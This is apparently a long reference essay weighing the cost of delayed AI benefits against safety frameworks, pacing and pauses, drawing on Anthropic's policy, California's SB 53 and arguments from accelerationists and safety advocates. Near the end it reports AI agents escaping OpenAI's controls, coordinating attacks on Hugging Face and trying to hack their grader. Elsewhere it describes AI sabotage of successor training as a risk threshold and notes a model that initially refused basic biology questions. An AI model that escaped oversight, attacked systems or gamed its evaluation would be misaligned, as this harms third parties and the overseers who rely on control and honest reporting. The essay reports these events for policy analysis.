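# The costs of slowing AI development as an objection to safety frameworks

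## Safety frameworks and the ways they slow AI

A safety framework is a company policy or a law that makes the training, release or use of an AI model depend on tests and safeguards. Such frameworks apply mainly to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. They aim to prevent disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with a model's help, or the loss of human control over an AI system. They can also make models arrive later or reach fewer people at first. The cost of delay is the benefit lost because a technology arrives later than it otherwise would. For someone who dies of a disease shortly before AI helps to cure it, that loss is permanent. Critics of safety frameworks argue that the loss is often too great, and defenders reply that delayed benefits still have value, while a catastrophe cannot be undone.

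### One policy and one law

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published a framework of its own since 2023. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is voluntary and turns on four capability thresholds, which are descriptions of things a model might become able to do:

- A model gives significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons.
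- A model can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need in order to design a new weapon of that kind.
- AI systems have enough access to sensitive assets, and enough capacity for subterfuge, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The likeliest place in the near term is inside an AI company, where they could tamper with the training of their successors.
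- AI automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields where fast progress could upset international security, AI research above all.

Each threshold requires protections. For the first, Anthropic promises classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), controlled access for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find holes in the safeguards, and security against model theft.

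Anthropic's policy is less strict about delay than its first edition was. In 2023 the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has, or will very soon have, a model past the fourth threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. Elsewhere it says that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic says it made the change because a developer that stopped alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace.

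California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes safety frameworks a legal requirement for the most advanced AI developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, which adds that the law extends protection for whistleblowers. Developers must also follow the framework they publish, and *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, notes civil penalties for violations. Earlier proposals included mandatory third-party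 audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but the law that passed was narrower, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

### Where the time goes

A safety framework can delay a model before training starts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is unhappy with its progress by then. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could run, and to work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*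 (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was a precaution and did not follow any security incident.

In the next step, testing, staff and outside experts probe a trained model for dangerous abilities, try to break its safeguards and write up what they find. The time this adds depends on how often a company must test and whether the launch has to wait for the results. Anthropic once required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It found that this schedule pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and extended the interval to six months in 2024. It now publishes its main risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, though a significantly more capable public model still needs its own analysis. Much of the testing therefore runs alongside development, and only the tests that must finish before launch delay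 a release.

A company can also finish a model and then limit who may use it. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that some launches have slipped as a result. A research group with trusted access may lose nothing from this kind of delay, while everyone else has to wait.

Safety frameworks can also slow AI by diverting resources. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, is not available for making models more capable while it is being used for safety research, and the same is true of staff time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and make them run efficiently,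 and was moving more than 100 others. Such moves slow capability improvements without necessarily delaying a launch, so the slowdown is hard to observe from outside. It may also be smaller than one would expect from the number of staff moved, because some alignment work makes a model better at following instructions, which customers also want.

Pacing means slowing the rate at which frontier capability improves without stopping it. Anthropic is trying a small version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, Nolan reports. Because such waits recur with every generation, a company that trained two such models a year would lose 28 days a year to the 14-day rule,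 and between 120 and 180 days to the longer one. These are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

The most drastic measure is a pause, which stops further gains in frontier capability for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The length of a fixed pause is known in advance, though the losses from the delay are not. A conditional pause could last months or decades, depending on how hard the condition is to meet.

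Few of these measures aim to slow AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued that they still count as slowing it. She counted three things as slowing: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She noted that demanding safety first implies slower progress.

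### Which benefits wait, and who pays

Safety rules can slow the training of new frontier models or the use of existing ones, and the losses differ. If a rule delays the next model, current ones stay on sale and hospitals, laboratories and firms can go on finding uses for them, so society loses only what the stronger model alone could have done. A rule that restricts a finished model, or keeps an existing one out of medicine, withholds benefits that AI can already provide. The best-known proposal for a pause was of the first type. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) makes clear that it applied to training beyond a set level and left alone other research and systems already on the market.

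Ojha points out in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that the benefits of a new model have to pass through hospitals, regulators, insurers and clinical trials before anyone feels them. If a drug discovered with AI must wait years for trials anyway, a six-month delay in the model could delay patients' access to the drug by six months, or by almost nothing if the trial system already has more candidate drugs than it can test.

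People arguing about regulation also often conflate compliance cost with the cost of delay. Compliance cost is the money and staff time a company spends on obeying a rule, including lawyers, auditors, reports and security engineers. The company pays it and can see it in its accounts, but the cost of delay falls mostly on other people, many of whom will never know they bore it. A rule can impose one without much of the other. An audit that runs alongside training may be expensive and delay nothing, while a 60-day wait takes almost no paperwork and might hold back a whole generation of models. But compliance work can itself cause delay. Security work that would normally go on in the background was one of Anthropic's two reasons for putting off pretraining.

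### The objection in its simplest form

The objection, in outline, is that a delay is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it postpones. Most defenders of safety frameworks could accept this test, but they disagree with critics about whether the delays caused by these frameworks pass it.

If a treatment would save a certain number of lives every year, postponing it by one year loses about one year's worth of those lives, not all the lives it will ever save. Estimates of the harm that a delay avoids need the same care, because the delay might prevent a disaster, only postpone it, or do neither.

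The losses and gains from a constraint also have to be measured against what would have happened without it. Suppose a law holds a new model back for six months, but the company would have spent four of those months on tests anyway. The law then delays the model's benefits by two months, and only the harm prevented by that extra delay counts in its favor. Or suppose a rival already sells a model nearly as good. Most users then lose little by waiting, but the gain in safety is also smaller, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use the rival's.

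In a remark that both Lotz and Constantin quote, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The delay is substantial for Anthropic's place in the race, but the public probably loses much less than six weeks of frontier progress, because competitors keep releasing models. For the same reason, the delay probably gives the public less protection. If every frontier company stopped for the same six weeks, the public would lose more progress and gain more protection.

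The objection applies more to some safeguards than to others. Protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and publishing policies take no time away from a training run. Most of what Senate Bill 53 requires is of this kind, so the main complaint against it is compliance cost. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its own policy. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so. The objection is strongest against long waiting periods and pauses. An argument that defeats a pause may therefore not apply to incident reporting, and a pause can't be defended on the grounds that incident reporting is easy.

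### How the dispute developed

In December 2022, Grace complained that even people who feared extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. That changed within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no laboratory stopped. The letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that companies were locked in a "race to the bottom". Over the same period, a loose online movement of technologists and investors called effective accelerationism demanded faster development, arguing that delay itself causes deaths and lost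 wealth. In 2025 California's governor signed Senate Bill 53, having vetoed a stricter forerunner in 2024.

The debate over slowing AI changed in September 2026, when the heads of the laboratories called for it themselves. On the 12th, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability but rejected a full pause. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Governments were less willing. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump said that slowing down would let China catch up, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeals as "fearmongering".

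## The case that slowing AI does more harm than good

Accelerationists want AI to develop faster, or at least oppose attempts to slow it. They make four main arguments. First, if AI is delayed, people will die whom it would have helped to save. Second, the world is dangerous without advanced AI too, so refusing the technology does not make anyone safe. Third, people who want to restrict a technology should have to prove that it is dangerous, because many past warnings about new technologies did not come true. Fourth, the investment behind AI might not return after an interruption. These arguments rest on different premises, so rebutting one may not rebut the others.

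### Deaths that faster AI might prevent

"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," wrote Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He argued that medicine is still primitive compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could remove many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.

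This is part of a larger claim about growth. Andreessen counts only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep raising living standards. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value. If that ratio held for AI, a delay that cost AI companies $1 billion would cost everyone else about $49 billion. But the ratio is for innovation in general, so it doesn't show whether a particular AI model would do more good than damage.

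404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman. Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question is weaker than it seems, because medical researchers use general-purpose models, which a stop to frontier training would also hold back. The second is harder for Andreessen to answer, because even if every slowdown causes deaths, some could prevent more than they cause.

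Matthew Barnett makes a more careful case against a pause in a series of online posts. He gives weight to the well-being of everyone alive today, and he objects to what he sees as the standard argument for a pause, in which preventing human extinction matters so much that even a slight reduction in the risk justifies any delay. He argues that a pause would delay medical advances, which might include treatments for ageing, and suggests that a ten-year delay could cause around a billion people to die early. He thinks supporters of a pause should address that trade-off rather than dismiss it by pointing to the far larger number of people who might live in the distant future.

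Barnett also doubts that anyone can favour technology in general and make an exception for AI. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold. AI would then drive most innovation, and stopping it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. One reply was that growth would still exceed 5% a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because firms would keep adapting existing models to robotics and other uses. That estimate may be too high, since a pause enforced by limiting chip supply would also slow robotics. Even so, any growth that existing models still brought would reduce the loss Barnett describes.

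The argument also holds only if the cures depend on advanced AI. Some people who want to slow down hope that ordinary research, helped by narrower AI tools, could produce treatments for ageing. Advocates of speed reply that decades of such research have achieved very little. Nobody has reached the age of 120 this century, and the best way to lengthen the lives of normal middle-aged laboratory mice is still to restrict their calories, a method known since the 1930s. This record shows that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show whether more capable AI would solve it, or how soon.

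Some of Barnett's views go beyond the interests of people alive today. He expects most of the valuable events of the future to happen among digital minds, and he compares a person who equates human extinction with the end of the world to a hunter-gatherer who saw the arrival of farming as the end of the world. He predicts that people and AIs will live together peacefully, and says that violence by AIs would be a terrible tragedy. Readers who find his view of extinction repellent can still accept his point about medicine. But a catastrophe would kill the same living people he wants to save, so his argument favours speed only if catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it, is low enough.

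### Whether blocking a cure is a harm

The word "murder" raises the question of whether a rule that delays a cure harms a patient who dies as a result, or only withholds a benefit. Readers debated this in online comments on a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the best time to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field.

A commenter who favoured acceleration said that someone who dies of cancer because others blocked the cure has suffered a harm, whatever it is called. An opponent answered that the patient can legally sue a factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or an agency that refused the research grant.

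The accelerationist thought that preventing a benefit counts as harm when it is done by force. Someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and on this view a government that forbids AI companies to speed up medicine also harms patients. The opponent replied that force does not determine whether someone is harmed. A surgeon who freely walks out in the middle of an operation harms the patient without using force, and someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people whom a later discovery would have helped.

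The opponent accepted that the dying patient is harmed, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator. The accelerationist admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

The dispute affects how much good a safety rule has to do to be justified. Most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Suppose a six-month wait would lead to 100,000 deaths and prevent 150,000 others. The wait is worth it if the 100,000 deaths count as forgone benefits, but saving 150,000 people may not be enough to justify it if the government has in effect killed the 100,000. The opponent objected that the word "harm" brings in this higher standard without any argument for it. The opponent said it would be fairer to speak of a cost in lives, and Bostrom himself writes of costs.

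The higher standard would also apply to AI companies. A company whose system kills people causes those deaths far more directly than a regulator causes deaths by delaying a cure. Anyone who thinks causing death is especially wrong therefore has more reason to object to a reckless release than to a delay. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can ignore the distinction and count lives on both sides, so neither view much supports the charge of murder.

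The distinction may still help in judging particular rules. Taking a working AI tool away from a hospital resembles the case of the surgeon who walks out, while postponing the training of the next model is closer to the refused grant, because no patient depends on that model yet.

### The dangers of a world without advanced AI

Accelerationists also deny that slowing down is the safe choice. Andreessen holds that a society without growth turns to infighting and eventually collapses. He credits technology with ending problems such as starvation, and vaccines with ending pandemics. Others point to civilisations that were cautious about innovation and still failed, because they were too poor and ignorant to deal with the dangers they faced. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI would leave humanity exposed for longer to plagues, wars and natural disasters, with weaker tools against them.

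Opponents of slowing AI are right that going without it also carries risk. How much delay this rules out depends on how large the risks are and how quickly they change. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a way to compare them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The post's example assumes a 0.1% chance each year that something else wipes out humanity, and a risk from deploying AGI that falls by a tenth of its value each year. Suppose also that a safe AGI would end the other dangers.

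If deploying AGI today carried a 20% risk of extinction and a year's delay cut that risk by a tenth, waiting a year would remove two percentage points of risk and add about 0.1 points from other causes, so waiting would be much better. The benefit of waiting shrinks as AGI gets safer. Once the deployment risk falls to about 1%, cutting it by a tenth removes only 0.1 points, which is no more than the delay adds. Below 1%, further delay makes extinction more likely. On these figures, the dangers of the status quo are a good argument against waiting for perfect safety, but a poor one for deploying a system with a 20% or even a 5% chance of killing everyone.

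If safety progressed more slowly, so that the deployment risk fell by only 1% of its value each year, the balance point would rise to nearly 10%. The result also depends on whose survival counts. According to the post, most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and will therefore accept larger risks than are best for humanity. An elderly person's chance of dying in a given year is far above 0.1%.

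A pause would also stop less work than the argument implies. If frontier training stopped, vaccine research would continue with the help of existing models. Advanced AI would not necessarily reduce the other dangers either, because a model that helps researchers design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen.

### Who has to prove what

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen treated fear of AI as the latest of many panics about new technology. His manifesto also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an activity that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. Accelerationists want to reverse the principle and make anyone who would ban a technology prove that it is dangerous. They argue that people often exaggerate the harm a new technology will do and rarely notice the harm done by a mistaken ban, because nobody can identify the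 patient whom an uninvented drug would have saved.

Nuclear power is one of Andreessen's examples. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000. The country built only a fraction of them, and Andreessen blames "bad ideas that effectively outlawed fission". The example is a serious one if nuclear power would have replaced a great deal of coal, because coal smoke has killed many people who had no say in the matter.

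The wider record is mixed, though. Manufacturers and governments understated the dangers of asbestos, leaded petrol and the drug thalidomide for years. In each case people discovered the damage and changed course, which was possible because enough of them were still alive and in charge. It would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Every past prediction of human extinction was wrong or premature, but this is weak evidence about the next one, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction.

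Ronak Mehta (2025), in *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform*, recalls two cases in which physicists accepted a heavy burden of proof because an experiment might conceivably destroy the world. During the first atomic bomb project, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that work should continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe later denied that there had been any threshold, because ignition was impossible. Decades later, some feared that the RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, might start a reaction that would consume the Earth. Physicists reassured them that the probability was below two in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this was not small, since multiplying it by a world population of about six billion gave 120 expected deaths. He calculated that the standards for ordinary radiation hazards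 would require a probability closer to one in a quadrillion per year.

AI companies could not meet such standards, and it isn't obvious that they should have to. No lives depended on building a particle collider, so postponing it did the public almost no harm. If advanced AI would save many lives each year, people could reasonably accept a larger risk to get it. But this means comparing expected losses, which makes the burden of proof largely irrelevant and requires evidence for the benefits. The cures that accelerationists expect and the catastrophes that their opponents expect are both predictions about a technology that does not yet exist, so a rule that discounts one should also discount the other.

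### Whether investment would return after a pause

Most estimates of the cost of a pause assume that progress resumes when the pause ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that it might not. wolajacy attributes AI progress to only two basic forces. One is Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. The other is growing investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. On this view, progress looks exponential because investment is now so large, but the pattern disappears after adjusting for spending. Because investors are easily frightened, wolajacy thinks a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, after which only Moore's law would drive progress.

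As a rough calculation, suppose that rising budgets and better chips together multiply the compute in the largest training runs by four each year, while better chips alone would double it every two years. A hundredfold increase would take a little over three years with rising budgets and more than 13 years without them. A six-month pause that ended the investment boom could therefore delay AI by about a decade. The author fears something worse, that superintelligence never arrives, and sums this up as "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The line reverses the title of a 2025 book about extinction from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

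Katja Grace (2026) had rejected that fear earlier the same month in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk of an extremely long stop, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

History gives each of them some support. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and it recovered both times, which counts against the idea that a pause would be permanent. But the recoveries took years, and a ten-year delay would mean losing large benefits if AI is as useful as accelerationists expect. Those collapses followed disappointment with what AI could do. A pause now would interrupt a technology that already has paying customers, who could keep using existing models, so investors would have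 better reason to return than they had then. The post also leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same chips. Some research on algorithms would survive a fall in investment, though it too needs compute for experiments.

The form of the pause also matters. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving favours a version in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if other companies don't follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a post by the blogger Scott Alexander against unilateral pauses attacked a strawman, and that its conclusions fail against a plan like this one. The company could keep improving its products and earning money from them, and investors would know that the stop might be temporary. Irving's plan does less to answer fears about an indefinite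 legal ban on the whole industry. The argument about momentum is strongest against such a ban, and very weak against a 60-day wait that investors can plan for.

### How much restraint accelerationists accept

Andreessen is near the extreme end of the opposition to slowing AI. In his manifesto, he relies on markets to discipline companies and treats any deceleration as deadly, which leaves almost no room for a safety rule that slows development. Barnett opposes a pause but not all regulation. He would prefer to give AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society, while restricting any human or AI who threatens violence. He concedes that a short pause of known length might bring some benefits if it had no other drawbacks. But he doubts a real pause would work that way, because he expects enforcement to require surveillance and state control more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons.

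Some accelerationists even favour pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible could support pacing if, for example, it prevented an accident that would lead governments to ban the technology for years.

David Sacks accepts restraint as long as companies choose it for themselves. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress that September, he told them to go ahead. He wrote that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. But he objected to what they wanted from the government, according to Constantin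 (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told them to stop asking it to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. However, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies could run a legal risk by following his advice without the waiver he opposes.

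In an interview the same month, Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In May, Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against an executive order that would have set up voluntary government vetting of new models, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the vetting. After President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework in June, Sacks warned against going further and creating an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States. He said America was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

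If every month counts, a month that Anthropic gives up by choice should count too. Sacks's position makes more sense as an objection to government control than to delay. In August he had accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Airlines and drug companies are examples, although nuclear power is a counterexample.

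Product liability, the alternative that Sacks prefers, has an advantage for anyone worried about delay because it lets companies release products without waiting for permission. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software, so claimants will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they could be made to pay for. It works much less well when the damages from a disaster would exceed everything the company owns, and it does not work at all when a disaster leaves nobody to sue.

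## The case that slower AI is worth its price

People who want to slow AI down mostly accept that people will die because of delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and he still wants AI companies to slow down. Others want far more, up to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. All of them share a basic argument but disagree about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe, and so about how much delay is worth accepting.

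### The argument they share

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the basic reasoning. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks in the essay only for himself. Premise by premise, the case for slowing goes like this:

1. Advanced AI could plausibly kill humanity or permanently take control from it.
2. Safety work takes time, so the risk is higher if companies reach a new level of capability before anyone knows how to make it safe.
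3. Nobody can undo such a catastrophe.
4. Humanity can still have most of AI's benefits if they arrive late.
5. Governments or companies can slow AI without creating dangers as large as the ones they avoid.

Someone who accepts all five premises has reason to want some slowing, but the premises don't establish how much. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. He argues that the amount of time these systems have would still matter, though critics doubt that extra time would be productive.

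He complains that opponents of restraint often avoid this logic. They can deny that going ahead would ever lead to extinction. But if they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, he says, their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a little unfair. Nobody knows in advance which scenario is the real one, so a slowdown would also delay cures in the scenarios where AI was going to be safe anyway. An opponent can admit that the dangerous scenarios exist and still think that a slowdown would do more harm than good overall.

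Carlsmith responds by separating the ability to slow down from the decision to do it. He calls developing that ability "building the brakes", and thinks the case for it is quite strong even for people who doubt that AI should slow down yet. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that evidence will someday justify a two-year stop. Having the brakes then causes an expected delay of about five months, all of it in cases where the evidence justifies stopping. But a government with brakes may use them when it shouldn't. Barnett, who expects enforcement to need heavy surveillance, would object to building them at all.

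Governments would slow AI development mainly by controlling compute, since frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape the controls can do more. Carlsmith also thinks it is easier to design a halt than a way to end one. An international body that approved each further step might need its members to share algorithms and other secrets, which they would resist. A halt without an agreed way to end it could delay AI much longer than anyone intended.

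He lists several ways that restraint could backfire, including by concentrating power, and still favours a serious effort at it.

### Benefits that never arrive

The premise that people can still enjoy AI's benefits if they come late is true of humanity as a whole, but false for those who die before a cure arrives, as Amodei's father did. It would be fairer to say that delay postpones the benefits for most people and denies them to some.

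Slowing AI and an AI catastrophe would both cause irreversible losses, but the losses from a catastrophe would be far larger, and it would end any chance of correcting the mistake. If a safety rule turns out to be too strict, a legislature can repeal it, and the people still alive get the benefits. Other things being equal, it is therefore reasonable to prefer the error that people can correct. But this doesn't show how large the risk must be to justify a delay, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million has little reason to accept one.

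Katja Grace takes the asymmetry much further, calling the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. She feels that people around her regard worry about over-regulation as the sophisticated position. She adds that when badly designed rules do damage, it will very often be by slowing AI unintentionally, so she counts most of that damage as over-regulation too.

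If the chance of extinction is substantial, Grace's comparison of the totals is hard to dispute. "Minuscule" is still the wrong word for a loss that could include many lives. Her description also depends on people correcting their mistakes fairly quickly, and the history of nuclear power suggests that they may not. Besides slowing development, some bad rules could raise the risk of catastrophe by moving frontier work to less careful companies. The danger of bad regulation would then be as large as the danger Grace wants to avoid.

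In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026), AI professor Emma Pierson writes that she hoped GPT-6, OpenAI's next major model, would be a disappointment, even though she would be among the first to benefit from faster medical progress. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. By 40, one in four women with the mutation has had breast cancer, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35 when she wrote the essay, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier.

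One reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where a system can practise without limit and get immediate feedback. Data on cancer come from slow experiments and clinical trials, and nobody may experiment freely on patients. She also thinks researchers haven't yet made full use of existing AI, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Her other reason is that more powerful models will affect much besides cancer, and institutions are unprepared for them.

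Pierson's example is the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it at first blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker predecessors. Days later the American government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. Pierson sees this as evidence of moving too fast. An accelerationist could cite the same events as evidence that safety measures take useful tools from cancer researchers.

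Pierson's essay shows that someone who stands to gain a great deal from a cure can still reasonably prefer delay. The argument carries less weight for a patient who expects to die within a year, or for anyone more hopeful about AI. Amodei, who was Pierson's mentor when both wanted to use AI to detect cancer, is far more hopeful. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay does more harm than Pierson supposes, so his support for slowing down has to depend more on the risks of AI.

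### Slowing down in order to go faster

The mildest case for pacing, in line with Rao's slogan, is that an accident could lead governments to ban AI. People can accept this argument without fearing extinction.

Suppose pacing delays AI by six months but cuts the chance of an accident followed by a ten-year ban from 20% to 10%. It then prevents an expected year of delay and adds only half a year, so even an accelerationist should accept it. If it cut the chance by only three percentage points, it would add more delay than it prevented. The argument therefore depends on a political forecast of how likely a ban is and how much pacing would reduce that likelihood.

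In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also finds pacing more attractive than a pause. He thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets people go faster when they are comfortable with security and slower when AI threatens to overwhelm their institutions. But he worries that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

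### Amodei's case for pacing without a pause

Amodei has made the most detailed proposal of any company leader. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the risks of stronger systems. He says researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

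Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He writes that this has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began escaping OpenAI's controls in May and soon reached the internet. In July they started hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of the month, and in August the public learned that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, writes that the agents coordinated to break out of their test environment and attack Hugging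 Face, exchanging tens of thousands of messages.

Amodei was worried because the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The attacks injured no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

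The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate to do serious things their developers never intended. Amodei's forecast of a botnet is an extrapolation that assumes capability will grow faster than defences. People could reconstruct much of what happened from the agents' messages, which supports his claim that current models are worth studying closely before companies build stronger ones.

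His September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, roughly the same access as employees so they could check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

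By the end of November he wanted legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
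- Embedded evaluators become compulsory at every frontier company.
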